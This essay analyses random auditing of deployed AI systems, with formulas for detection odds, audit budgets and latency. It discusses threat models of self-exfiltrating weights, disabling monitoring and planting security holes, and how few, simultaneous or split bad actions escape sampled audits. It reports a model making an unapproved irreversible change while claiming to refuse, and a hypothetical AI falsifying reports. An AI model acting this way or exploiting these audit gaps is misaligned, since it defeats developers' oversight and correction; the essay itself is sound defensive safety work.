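# Why sparse random audits fail against a few irreversible AI actions, such as copying out model weights

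## What random auditing promises, and which failures escape it

Random auditing is a way of supervising an AI system while it is in use. The developer audits a small random sample of the system's actions and retrains the system on the mistakes found. An *action* is one unit of work that somebody can check separately, such as a command, a change to a program or a whole task. An *audit* is a careful and costly check of one action, by people or by a strong AI-assisted process. The method works well against faults that do harm only by repetition, because a fault that keeps recurring will eventually appear in the sample. It works badly when one action or a handful can do irreversible harm, because the sample may miss all of them, and even if it includes one, the audit may finish too late to prevent the harm.

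### Why developers would check only a sample

Developers use AI systems because the systems are cheaper and faster than people, but careful review reduces both advantages. Reviewing AI-written code line by line can take an engineer so much effort that the developer might as well have asked the engineer to write the code.

Suppose a coding system makes 10,000 changes a day and a proper audit of one change takes an hour. Auditing every change would take 1,250 reviewers working eight-hour days, while auditing one in a hundred would take about a dozen. From here on, *T* is the total number of actions (10,000 in this example), *m* is the number of audits (100), and *p* is the audit rate, the share of actions picked at random for audit (1%).

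This arithmetic depends on what counts as one unit to audit, which nobody has settled for systems that work alone for hours. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the question among its open problems. A single command is quick to check but shows little of what the system was doing, and auditing a whole day's run to see more takes far more work.

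The other extreme from sampling is to have a person watch every action and stop the bad ones. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues studied this arrangement for systems that learn by trial and error. They judged that, for one common family of these systems, a human ready to intervene was at that time the only way to prevent every catastrophe. To reduce the human labour, they trained a second system to imitate the human's interventions, and tested the approach on Atari video games.

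### The audit-and-retrain loop

The loop has four steps.

1. The developer deploys the model, and the model acts.
2. After each action, a random draw with probability *p* decides whether that action goes to audit.
3. Auditors judge each chosen action good or bad. They recognise a bad action as bad with some probability *q*, the recognition rate, which falls below 1 when the work is hard to judge.
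4. The developer retrains the model on the judged actions and puts the new version into service.

Researchers call the last step *online training*, which means training the model during deployment on the actions it has just taken. There is always a delay between an action and the correction that its audit allows. This delay is the latency *k*, measured in actions or in time.

Retraining adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that together determine how it responds to any input. A large language model has billions of them. After retraining, actions like the ones that auditors marked as bad should become less likely. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model. Retraining the developer's copy doesn't change any other copy.

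Retraining an AI system on a recognised mistake does not always teach it the intended lesson. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend), gave an example on the interview podcast AXRP (2021). An AI system runs a warehouse, and figures on how well the deliveries went are sent back to the data centre that trains it. The system falsifies the figures, and people find out and add the episode to the training data, marked as bad. Retraining might then produce a system that makes the deliveries honestly, or one that falsifies the figures only when it can keep the correction from reaching the data centre. Both behaviours are consistent with the added episode. Christiano's example was hypothetical, so it does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. It does show that good auditors are not enough, because their verdicts must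 also keep reaching the training process.

### What a random draw adds to testing before release

Careful checking before deployment may not be enough to replace auditing during deployment, because good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. Much ordinary machine learning does its checking beforehand, with developers collecting and labelling data, training a model and then deploying it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe one way this can fail, which they call goal misgeneralisation. A model learns to competently pursue a wrong goal that produces good results in training but bad ones in new situations. This can happen even if the developer specified the right goal and the model isn't deceptive.

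A model that can distinguish deployment from training could behave well on every test and arbitrarily badly on any input that clearly comes from real use. Its test results would then provide almost no evidence of how it behaves after release.

Random auditing removes that distinction because it checks deployment actions and selects them after the model has acted. The idea goes back to Christiano's early essays. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* starts with three familiar arrangements, in which a machine runs unsupervised, follows a person's orders, or acts while a person watches and can override it. Christiano proposed a fourth, in which the machine has a very small probability of consulting a person before each action and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have said.

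Christiano's reasons were that human time is expensive and people answer slowly. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, a person gives feedback only when a biased coin comes up heads, perhaps 0.001% of the time. At that rate, a million decisions would require about ten consultations. The answer may arrive long after the decision, so the person can think for as long as the question deserves, and one reviewer could oversee thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. Christiano acknowledged that a flexible autonomous system that aimed to cut people out of the loop would have many opportunities to do so, and that consulting people at random would not fundamentally change that.

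A companion essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes a version closer to ordinary practice, in which people label a random subset of a deployed system's decisions and the system trains on those labels. As long as the system cannot predict which decisions will be selected, it cannot notice any difference between those that become training data and the rest. Even if it is certain that it is deployed, it cannot tell which of its actions an auditor will check, so it cannot save its bad behaviour for the unaudited ones. Christiano thought the full procedure was more than most applications would need, and he doubted that anyone would ever have to select the decisions with cryptographic random numbers. He valued it as a scheme that would take little effort and hold up in extreme cases.

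Audited actions are a random sample of everything the model does. The share of bad actions among them is therefore an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole deployment, leaving aside bad actions that auditors fail to recognise. But an unbiased estimate doesn't ensure that the audit catches any particular bad action. If a model takes five bad actions in a million, an audit of one action in a hundred will most likely miss all five, which matters if those five can do serious harm.

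### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Christiano used the term *low-stakes* for situations in which the loop is enough. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only the system's average behaviour counts, over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain. This requires that no AI system can corrupt its training quickly or seize control of resources from people. If one tries, the developer must have time to gather data on the attempt and train against it before anything irreversible happens.

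Under these conditions, a developer does not have to foresee every tricky situation. The system may do badly for a while on unfamiliar inputs, but training on those inputs corrects it. The total harm is small because the bad period is short and each error is small. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned model would grow more slowly than the number of actions.

Christiano divided alignment, roughly, into two subproblems, low stakes and the handling of catastrophes. He began with low stakes because he knew how to define it and did not quite know how to formulate the rest. He accepted as accurate another researcher's summary, including its statement that the low-stakes assumption would probably fail in practice. In an earlier essay, *learning with catastrophes*, he defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once,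 such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. Ordinary machine learning, he wrote, typically has no reliable way to avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, call a setting low-stakes if no single action is catastrophic. Christiano's earlier definition is stricter, which matters for auditing. If a disaster takes three actions, no single one is catastrophic, yet a small random sample is still very likely to miss all three. The useful quantity is the number of *bad actions needed*, *b*, which is the smallest number of bad actions that produces an unacceptable outcome. A setting is low-stakes if *b* is large and the bad actions take long enough for corrections to arrive between them.

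Whether the stakes are low in this sense depends on the deployment. A model that is low-stakes on an isolated computer may be high-stakes if it has a password to the developer's servers. Buhl and colleagues, who build on Christiano's definition, use a hypothetical case to show how much arranging it can take to make the low-stakes claim plausible. An AI company uses a model for research inside a data centre with no outside connection. The model works for a fixed period, say twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The resets limit how many actions the model can coordinate. AI systems also check every action by debating it, so the design keeps the retraining but replaces the sample with a check of everything that takes fewer resources. Even so, Buhl and colleagues expect the low-stakes claim probably will not hold for the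 most dangerous superhuman systems. They also note that a model may grow more capable through online training, and so become able to do the same harm in fewer actions.

Low-stakes actions can still cause harm. Christiano pointed out that a world with slow institutions and many safeguards could still deteriorate in thousands of small steps if people could not understand any of them. Random audits would easily find those steps, but the auditors would see nothing wrong with them.

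### Recognition, sampling and latency failures

Three examples of high-stakes actions recur in discussions of auditing:

- **Self-exfiltration:** a model copies its own weights to a computer that its developer does not control, where retraining cannot reach the copy.
- **Disabling monitoring:** a model switches off the logging, the audits or the online training on which any later correction depends.
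- **Inserting a security hole:** a model writes a flaw into software that an intruder, or the model itself, can use later.

In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, who research the oversight of untrusted AI systems, proposed sorting the failures that remain under random auditing by which part of the process would have had to work better. The security hole can illustrate these categories.

A *recognition failure* occurs when an auditor reads the change that contains the hole and approves it. Greenblatt and Roger call this an auditing failure. It is part of the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to give accurate feedback on an AI system's work when human judges have limited skill and time. Some recognition failures happen because auditors look at actions one at a time. Two changes to a program may each be sound and still open a hole together, because each rests on an assumption that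 the other breaks.

Suppose instead that any competent auditor would have spotted the hole, but the random draw never picked that change. Greenblatt and Roger would call this a *sampling failure*. It is a risk whenever *b* is small compared with the number of actions that go unaudited between audits.

In a *latency failure*, the bad change is sampled and the auditor recognises it, but only after an intruder has used the security hole. The problem is worse at scale because a developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once. If many of them act badly within the same few minutes, the sample will contain plenty of evidence, but nobody will have had time to read it. The developer could remove the delay by running a single copy and waiting for each verdict before allowing the next action, but this would also remove most of the reason for using the system.

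Sampling and latency failures together make up the *concentrated failures*, in which an AI does irreversible harm with so few actions, or so quickly, that auditing has no chance to stop it.

This division overlaps with the one between low and high stakes, but they are not the same. Low stakes is an assumption that simplifies the problem, while Greenblatt and Roger's categories concern the remedy. If the stakes are low, any serious failure of random auditing must be a recognition failure, because auditors will certainly see some part of a fault that takes many actions over a long time. If the stakes are high, the failure can be of any kind. For example, a model might break into its developer's servers in a handful of actions that even the best available audit would judge innocent. This would be a high-stakes recognition failure, and auditing every action immediately would not prevent it.

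The categories can also overlap in a single case. Suppose that auditors would recognise only a quarter of the bad actions they see, and that random selection sends them only a fifth of all actions. If harm follows, either better auditors or a higher audit rate might have been enough to stop it. Self-exfiltration, disabling monitoring and planting holes may take very few bad actions, in which case the outcome depends heavily on how *p* and *q* combine over those few actions.

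## How many bad actions a random audit can catch

A bad action comes to light only if the random draw picks it, with probability *p*, and the auditor then recognises it as bad, with probability *q*. A single bad action therefore leads to detection with probability pq and escapes with probability 1 − pq. If the model takes *b* bad actions, and whether one escapes has no bearing on whether another does, then all of them escape with probability (1 − pq)^b. The chance of catching at least one is

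1 − (1 − pq)^b

With perfect auditors (*q* = 1) and an audit rate of 2%, each bad action has a 98% chance of escaping detection. Twenty bad actions all escape with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so the audit catches at least one with probability 0.33. If a single action can do the harm, the audit catches it with probability 0.02. The developer has an even chance of catching at least one bad action only when the harm takes about 35 of them, and a 95% chance only when it takes about 149.

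Veterinary epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the chance that inspectors will notice an infected herd. In *Comparison of Alternative Meat Inspection Regimes for Pigs From Non-Controlled Housing*, *p* corresponds to the share of the herd already slaughtered, *q* to the sensitivity of the inspection, and the exponent to the number of infected pigs. The modelled farm sends its 1,200 pigs to slaughter in six batches of 200. If 12 pigs are infected and inspectors never miss an infected pig they examine, they have about an 89% chance of finding the infection in the first batch. If only one pig is infected, the chance is 17%.

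### The audit rate needed for 95% detection

A developer will usually want to run the calculation the other way, choosing a detection probability and asking how much auditing it takes. For 95% detection the formula rearranges to

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/b)) / q

The table shows how many bad actions a random audit can catch if the auditors are perfect. Its last two columns are for the coding system from the previous section, which makes 10,000 changes a day, each taking a reviewer an hour to audit.

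| Bad actions needed (*b*) | Audit rate for 95% detection | Audits a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 4 |
| 100 | 3% | 295 | 37 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,391 | 174 |
| 5 | 45% | 4,507 | 563 |
| 2 | 78% | 7,764 | 970 |
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 | 1,188 |

For *b* of 20 or more, the required rate is roughly 3 divided by *b*, so halving the number of bad actions needed roughly doubles the work. As *b* falls below 20, the rate climbs more slowly because it cannot exceed 100%. At *b* = 5, the developer must check nearly half of everything the system does, which removes most of the saving from sampling.

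If auditors recognise only a fraction *q* of the bad actions they see, the audit rate that perfect auditors would need must be divided by *q*. Auditors who recognise half need to audit 90% of actions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad action when *b* is 5. When *b* is 2, they would need a rate of 155%, so even auditing every action would not give them a 95% chance.

To rule out a single disastrous action with certainty, a developer would have to audit every action with a method that never errs. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes the same requirements for proving that a population is free of an infection. Every individual would have to be tested with a perfect test, and since neither condition is achievable, absolute proof is impossible.

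### Why the number matters and the share hardly does

The total number of actions, *T*, does not appear in the formula. Suppose one system takes 20 bad actions out of 1,000 and another takes 20 out of a million. The bad share is 2% in the first and 0.002% in the second, but a 2% audit has the same 33% chance of catching at least one bad action in both, because each action is selected for audit independently. The audit would review about 20 actions in the small system and 20,000 in the large one.

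In surveys, by contrast, the chance of finding a case usually depends on the share of the population affected. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* reports on 1,248 stored animal samples from Thailand. It calculates the chance of finding the virus as 1 − (1 − d)^n, where *d* is the infected share and *n* is the number of samples. If 0.5% of animals carried the virus, 1,248 samples would almost certainly include a positive one. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 71%. Population size doesn't appear in this formula either, but here the reason is that the number of tests is fixed, rather than the fraction tested.

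A developer with a fixed team of reviewers is in the same position as the virologists. As the system does more work, the same *m* audits cover a smaller fraction of it, so the chance of catching a given handful of bad actions falls.

The Thai study also uses the *rule of three*: if *n* random tests all come back negative, then with 95% confidence the true share of positives is below about 3/*n*. If a developer randomly audits 20,000 of an AI system's million actions, with perfect auditors, and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad actions is probably below 0.015%. That still allows for up to about 150 bad actions, when five can do irreversible harm.

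The share matters slightly if the developer audits a fixed number of actions instead of deciding separately at random whether to audit each one, because each harmless action picked leaves fewer to pick from. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* gives the exact formula, which uses the hypergeometric distribution, and applies it to a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. A perfect test on 20 of them would find an infected animal with probability 0.492, compared with 0.488 from the simpler formula. In a deployment with millions of actions, the difference is too small to notice.

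### Missed by the draw or missed by the auditor

In the example at the end of the previous section, auditors see a random fifth of all actions and recognise a quarter of the bad ones they see, so pq, the chance of catching any one bad action, is 0.05. If the harm takes ten bad actions, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The remaining 60% consists of about 11% of cases in which the draw picks none of the ten bad actions, and 49% in which auditors check at least one but pass all those they check as good. If auditors recognised every bad action they checked, detection would rise to 89%. Auditing every action with the same weak auditors would raise detection slightly more, to 94%, because raising *p* from a fifth to one multiplies *pq* by five, while raising *q* from a quarter to one multiplies it by four. But auditing every action would take five times as many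 audits.

Epidemiologists often split detection into more than two steps. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* follows a case of foot-and-mouth disease from the animal that shows signs, to the farmer who notices them, to the vet who suspects the disease and takes samples, to the laboratory that finds it. The chance of detection is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. An AI audit also needs somebody to have logged the action, and somebody to pass the auditor's verdict on to a person who can act on it. A low chance at any step lowers the product, and sampling more actions doesn't improve the other steps.

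The highest *q* an audit can reach depends partly on what the auditor looks at. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on tasks in a simulated business system and measured damage by comparing the database before and after each run. One family of models made an irreversible change that needed prior approval while saying it had refused. A grader reading the transcript would score those runs as safe refusals, so a transcript audit would have a recognition rate close to zero for this kind of damage, however carefully people read.

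Checking the result instead of the transcript also misses some harms. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compared AI judges that saw the record of an agent's actions with judges that saw the environment it had changed, and the two missed different harms. Combining their separate verdicts was worthwhile, and it worked better than giving one judge both kinds of evidence, because a judge that already had an account of what happened stopped inspecting the environment.

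### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that each bad action has an independent chance of being caught. The developer can make the selection independent by picking each action to audit separately and unpredictably. If the developer samples in batches, the selection is no longer independent. Suppose auditors pick 2% of task runs and read each one in full. If all 20 bad actions are in one run, the chance of seeing any of them is 2%, not the 33% that the calculation gives.

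Animals come in batches too, so Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, warns against formulas that assume independence. Cows in one pen tend to share infections, so the tenth cow from a pen adds less information than the first from another. For surveys that estimate how common a disease is, one correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (n − 1)r, where *n* is the number of animals tested per group and *r* measures how alike the members of a group are. With 20 animals tested per herd and an *r* of 0.1, the survey needs 2.9 times as many animals.

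Independence is harder to defend for recognition. An average recognition rate of one quarter could mean that auditors have a one-in-four chance of recognising each bad action they audit, or that they always recognise a quarter of the kinds of bad action and never recognise the rest. In the second case, if the ten bad actions in the earlier example are all of one kind, the chance of detection falls from 40% to about 22%. Auditing every action raises it only to 25%, compared with 94% under the formula. Auditing more actions helps when auditors are careless or tired, but not when they lack the knowledge to see what is wrong.

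The formula also assumes that a bad action looks bad on its own, but two changes can each be sound and still open a security hole in combination. If the auditor has to read both to catch the problem, a 2% audit that picks actions independently has a 0.02 × 0.02 chance of picking both, or one in 2,500. Ten such pairs contain 20 bad actions, but the chance of catching at least one pair is about 0.4%. If the auditor always looks up the other changes that interact with the one drawn, drawing either member of a pair is enough, and the chance of catching a given pair rises to about 4%. This makes each audit slower, and the auditor has to know where to look.

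Rules that add up weak evidence have the same problem. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), an agent's record is flagged if one action is judged malicious or three separate actions are judged suspicious. This rule is sensible when auditors can examine the record at length, but under a 2% random audit, an agent that takes 20 merely suspicious actions would have three or more of them sampled less than 1% of the time.

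### Detection is not prevention

So far, success has meant that auditors catch at least one bad action at some point. To prevent irreversible harm, they must also reach their verdict before the AI takes the last action that the harm requires.

Suppose a developer runs 500 copies of a model, and each takes one bad action in the same minute. A 2% audit will pick about ten of the 500, and the chance that it picks none is roughly 1 in 24,000. If the auditors make no mistakes, they are almost certain to catch at least one bad action. But they deliver their verdicts the next day, and if the 500 actions together were enough for the harm, it was complete within the minute. Auditing every action would not prevent the harm either, because the verdicts would still arrive a day late.

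In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano says the damage possible before retraining is at most *k* times the most damage a single action can do, where the latency *k* is the number of actions taken before retraining. For the coding system with 10,000 changes a day, *k* is 10,000 if retraining is delayed by one day.

The same formula gives the chance of prevention if *b* counts only the bad actions whose verdicts can arrive before the last bad action. If a model takes one bad action a day for 20 days and each verdict takes four and a half days, only the verdicts on the first 15 can arrive in time. A 2% audit then has a 26% chance of preventing the harm, compared with a 33% chance of detecting it. For the 500 copies, no verdict can arrive before the last copy, so the chance of prevention is zero.

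It is also zero whenever *b* is 1, whatever the audit rate or auditor, if the audit comes after the action, because no earlier bad action could have given a warning. Faster review shortens the delay but doesn't change this. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with an AI-based system that reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. The coding system above takes about 200 actions in that time, far fewer than 10,000, but a single irreversible action would still be over before the review began. The outlet adds that lower latency could eventually allow checks before actions take place.

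Checking actions before they are carried out gives an auditor the chance to block an irreversible one, but a small random sample will still probably miss it. If the developer holds a random 2% of actions until an auditor approves them, a single disastrous action has a 2% chance of being held. To stop it reliably, the developer has to hold every action that could do such harm, and the auditor has to recognise the bad one.

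### Failed attempts and preparations

One reply is that *b* is usually larger than it looks. Copying out model weights might take one command, but a model would probably have to find the files, get access and arrange somewhere to send them first, and it might fail several times before succeeding. If auditors would recognise these earlier actions as bad, each one gives the audit another chance to catch the model.

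This reply gets some support from *Catching AIs red-handed*, an essay by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems that may be working against their developers. The essay says a serious escape attempt would probably involve more than five actions, partly because developers can arrange their security so that no single copy of the model can escape alone. It also considers a model that makes more than 1,000 attempts over a deployment and cannot tell whether it is early or late in that deployment. If people carefully oversee only the first 0.25% of the deployment, they have a 92% chance of encountering an attempt, though they might still fail to notice it.

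A thousand attempts give a random audit plenty of chances to catch one, but six actions at a 2% audit rate give only an 11% chance of detection, even if auditors would recognise every one. They probably wouldn't, because well-behaved models also routinely list files and request access. An attempt can also fail without anyone detecting it, for example if it needs a second copy of the model to continue it and that copy doesn't.

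How many failures would be enough? Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and auditors catch a failed attempt with probability pq before the next one begins. The chance that they catch a failure before the first success is

pq(1 − s) / (s + pq(1 − s))

Suppose auditors check 2% of actions and recognize every bad action they check. If a model keeps attempting an irreversible action and each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, the auditors have a 15% chance of catching a failed attempt before one succeeds. For that chance to reach 95%, only about one attempt in a thousand can succeed. Audits can therefore catch a clumsy model that fails often and visibly over a period much longer than the audit delay, but they offer little protection against a model that usually succeeds or rarely tries.

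It also matters whether the repeated events are tests or real failures. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model Khurdi tested, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs (16%). At that rate, a single test run would miss the fault 84% of the time, while 18 runs would reveal it with about 95% probability. Simulated runs do no real harm, so Khurdi's result is a good argument for repeating tests. In deployment, however, each of the five damaging runs would have been a completed breach. Khurdi labelled the result exploratory, and it comes from a single task, so the 16% rate is rough.

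### When one catch is enough

The other reply is that auditors do not need to catch every bad action. Copies of a model share the same weights, so one clear case is evidence about all of them, and the developer can withdraw the model at once. Redwood Research argues that this also puts pressure on a misaligned model, since it could lose every later chance if an attempt fails.

The argument is sound, and the detection formula already relies on it by counting one catch as a success, but its value depends on what the developer does after a catch. Redwood Research supposes that safeguards catch 99% of attempts and that the remaining 1% succeed. If nothing changes after a catch, a model that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each catch lets the developer halve the next attempt's chance of success, the overall chance is about 2%. If the developer shuts the model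 down at the first catch, the overall chance is 1%, because the model gets only one attempt.

Those figures assume a 99% catch rate, which random audits at a 2% rate reach only if the harm takes about 228 actions. When one action is enough, the model's first attempt succeeds 98 times in 100, and a firm policy of shutting the model down after a catch applies only in the other two cases.

Even if an audit catches a bad action in time, the developer may keep the model deployed. Redwood Research expects many stakeholders to oppose a shutdown, and points out that customer contracts may penalise the developer for taking the model offline. It recommends that developers commit to the shutdown policy in advance and write exceptions into those contracts. Redwood Research's later essay *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* discusses what to do when a developer keeps using a model despite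 strong evidence that it is working against them. Retraining the model on the one caught action is a weaker response than withdrawing it, because the model may learn a narrower lesson than the developer intended.

False alarms make a strict policy harder to keep. Auditing 2% of the coding system's actions produces 200 verdicts a day, and if auditors wrongly condemn one good action in a hundred, they will raise about two false alarms daily. No developer would shut down for each of them. Redwood Research therefore counts a catch only when the developer is extremely confident in it. Reaching that confidence will probably take a long investigation, and Redwood suggests that the developer could suspend the model in the meantime. If the developer keeps the model running instead, the investigation adds to the latency.

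## How the audit budget grows with the worst single error

If *M* is the total harm at which an outcome counts as unacceptable, and ρ (rho) is the most harm a single action can do, then it takes roughly *b* = *M*/ρ bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. Giving a system access to more valuable files or more powerful commands raises ρ and lowers *b*, so the developer must audit more actions to get the same protection.

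How fast the audit budget grows with ρ depends on the guarantee the developer wants. If the aim is to catch at least one bad action, the budget grows in proportion to ρ at first, then levels off near a check of every action. If the aim is to measure the average loss whatever the pattern of errors, or to guarantee that retraining keeps the total loss small, the budget grows with the square of ρ. In all these cases, random auditing eventually becomes useless as ρ grows. Either the budget reaches a full check, so sampling saves nothing, or the guarantee allows a loss as large as everything at stake, so it would hold for any system, however badly it behaved.

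The coding system in the earlier example makes 10,000 changes a day. Suppose an ordinary bug does 1 unit of harm and a daily total of 1,000 units is unacceptable.

### The budget for catching one bad action

Let β be the chance of missing every bad action that the developer is willing to accept. Putting *M*/ρ in place of *b* in the detection formula gives the audit rate that perfect auditors need:

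p = 1 − β^(ρ/M)

With β at 5%, doubling ρ from 10 to 20 almost doubles the number of audits a day, from 295 to 582. When ρ is small compared with *M*, p is very close to ln(1/β) × ρ/*M*, which is about 3ρ/*M* for this β.

The curve then flattens as the budget approaches the total number of actions. Doubling ρ from 500 to 1,000 increases the number of audits by less than a quarter, but only because few actions are left unaudited.

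With imperfect auditors, the required audit rate reaches 100% at a lower ρ. If they recognise half of the bad actions they see, the required rate doubles and passes 100% once ρ is above about 231. Above that value, a developer who audits every change still has less than a 95% chance of catching at least one bad action.

The developer also has to know ρ. Suppose the developer budgets for 295 audits, believing that no change can do more than 10 units of harm, but some changes can do 100. Ten bad changes are then enough for a disaster, and the chance of catching at least one of them is 26% instead of 95%.

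Election officials have the same problem when they check electronic vote counts by recounting the paper ballots from a random sample of precincts. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, calculate *b* from the winner's margin and the largest share of votes that a cheat could shift in one precinct. In a county with 400 precincts of equal size and a margin of 1%, a cheat who can shift at most 20% of the votes in any precinct has to corrupt ten of them. Officials then need to recount 103 precincts to have a 95% chance of finding a corrupted one. By the same formula, they would need to recount about 180 if the cheat could shift 40% of the votes in a precinct, and 311 if the cheat could shift all of them.

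The 20% limit comes from two other researchers, Dopp and Stenger, who thought a cheat would not dare to change more than that. It therefore rests on a judgement about what people would notice without an audit. A developer's figure for ρ needs similar support, for example from limits on what the system can access.

Aslam and colleagues also criticise laws that fix the audit rate in advance, such as the 1% California required when they wrote. In the 400-precinct county, auditing 1% means checking four precincts, which gives about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten corrupted ones. The same 1% might be ample after a landslide. For an AI system, a fixed audit rate gives less protection each time the developer extends the system's permissions.

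### Auditing the dangerous actions more often

So far the worst action has set the audit rate for every action, which wastes audits if most actions can do little harm. *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, instead bases each precinct's chance of a recount on how much a cheat could gain there. It assumes that the cheat knows these chances but not which precincts the officials will draw. On data from Ohio and Minnesota, this cut the number of ballots to recount by a factor of two or three compared with methods based on uniform sampling.

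The same idea works for AI actions. If action *i* can do at most ρ_i units of harm, the developer audits it with probability 1 − β^(ρ_i/M). The chance that a group of bad actions escapes audit is then β raised to the power of their combined possible harm divided by *M*. Any group that can do *M* units of harm, whether through one large action or hundreds of small ones, escapes with probability at most β.

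Suppose that 100 of the day's 10,000 changes affect login code or release systems and could each do 1,000 units of harm, while the other 9,900 could do 1 unit each. A uniform audit needs 9,500 checks. The graded audit needs 95 checks of the dangerous changes and about 30 of the rest, or 125 in all.

The saving depends on sorting the changes correctly. Election officials know how many people voted in each precinct before they start, but a developer has to judge what a change to a program could do, and a change that looks minor may open a security hole. If the developer mistakes a dangerous change for a minor one, it has only a 0.3% chance of being audited. Even with perfect sorting, the developer audits nearly all of the dangerous changes, so sampling saves almost no work on those.

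### Estimating the average loss

A developer can also use random audits to estimate the average loss per action. For the coding system, keeping the day's total loss below 1,000 units means keeping the average below a limit, ε, of 0.1 units.

If the developer audits *m* random changes and finds no harm in any, the share of harmful changes is below 3/*m* with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. No change causes a loss greater than ρ, so the average loss is below 3ρ/*m*. Ruling out an average loss above ε therefore takes about 3ρ/ε audits. If ε is 0.1, that is 30 audits when ρ is 1 and 3,000 when ρ is 100.

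Aslam and colleagues explain the 3 as the average number of bad items the sample should contain. A sample expected to contain three will contain none only about 5% of the time. If a total of *M* over *T* actions is unacceptable, then ε is *M*/*T*, and 3ρ/ε audits amount to a share 3ρ/*M* of all actions. This share follows the straight part of the earlier curve but never bends, because the rule of three treats each audit as a fresh draw that may pick the same action twice. Aslam and colleagues note that the required sample can exceed the number of items when *b* is below 3. At ρ = 1,000 the rule gives 30,000 audits for 10,000 changes, so the developer would check every change.

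This calculation works only if the audits find nothing. For losses that can take any value between 0 and ρ, in any pattern, the usual tool is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It limits the chance that the average of *m* random audits differs from the true average by ε or more:

chance of a miss ≤ 2 × exp(−2mε²/ρ²)

If the developer accepts a chance δ of such a miss, the number of audits needed is

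m = ρ² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 184 audits for ρ = 1 and about 1.8 million for ρ = 100. The second figure is more than the coding system's entire output for six months.

Multiplying ρ by 100 multiplies the first budget by 100 and the second by 10,000. The difference comes from how widely the losses can vary. The average of *m* random values typically differs from the true average by their standard deviation divided by √*m*. Losses between 0 and ρ vary most when half are 0 and half are ρ, which gives a standard deviation of ρ/2. To reduce ρ/(2√*m*) to ε, the developer needs *m* = ρ²/(4ε²), which is quadratic in ρ. If instead almost every loss is 0 and the average is only about ε, the standard deviation is about √(ρε), so the developer needs *m* to be about ρ/ε, which is linear in ρ.

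Hoeffding's inequality applies to a system that fails half the time as well as one that almost never fails, so its budget is far too high for a developer whose system is mostly harmless. The budget of 3ρ/ε audits assumes no serious errors are found, but it stays linear in ρ/ε if the audits find a few. If they find exactly one, the developer needs about 4.7ρ/ε audits to rule out an average above ε. The linear budget is more realistic for a system with rare but serious errors, though it is still high when ρ is large.

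Both calculations assume that whether an action is bad does not depend on whether somebody audits it. This holds if the auditors choose actions at random after the model has taken them and the model cannot predict the choice. Even then, the result covers only the period the auditors sampled. If a model behaves well on Monday but finds an opportunity to do harm on Tuesday, an audit of Monday's actions will find nothing wrong. Retraining also limits the result, because audits of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

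### Christiano's bound for a system that keeps learning

Online learning theory deals with systems that change as they go, and it needs no assumption that tomorrow will resemble today. Its usual measure is *regret*, the total value lost compared with what a reference policy would have achieved. Christiano used it to define the low-stakes setting exactly. His goal for a system that takes *T* actions is a regret, compared with an aligned model, of at most

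O(ρk√T)

The O means "up to a constant factor".

Comparing a series of alternative histories shows how ρ affects the total regret. In the first, an aligned model takes every action. In the second, the real model takes the first action and an aligned model takes the rest. In the third, the real model takes the first two, and so on until it takes them all. Each history differs from the next in who takes one action, and ρ is the largest loss that this change can cause, including all its later effects. Adding up the losses from each change gives the total regret, which could reach ρ*T* without any learning.

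Learning can slow the growth of total regret from *T* to √*T*, so the average regret per action shrinks as the deployment goes on. After each action, the developer adjusts the model slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The developer gets the √*T* rate by choosing the adjustment size that best balances correcting errors quickly against changing the model too much for each new example.

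The latency *k* matters because the model cannot learn from an action until *k* actions later, and may repeat the error in the meantime. Christiano worked through the case *k* = 1 and expected longer delays to be basically the same.

The √*T* result requires a *convex* loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl when plotted against the model's weights. The slope of such a loss at any point limits how much lower the loss could be at any other point, and the proof uses this limit at every step. A neural network's loss has many separate low points, so the slope doesn't give this limit and the proof doesn't hold.

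Christiano acknowledged this. He answered that if training cannot find the best weights, the aligned model used as the standard suffers too, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He called this argument heuristic, thought the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with it, and said he would revise his view if new evidence went the other way. He also assumed a perfect training signal, though he admitted that nobody can compute the true value of each decision.

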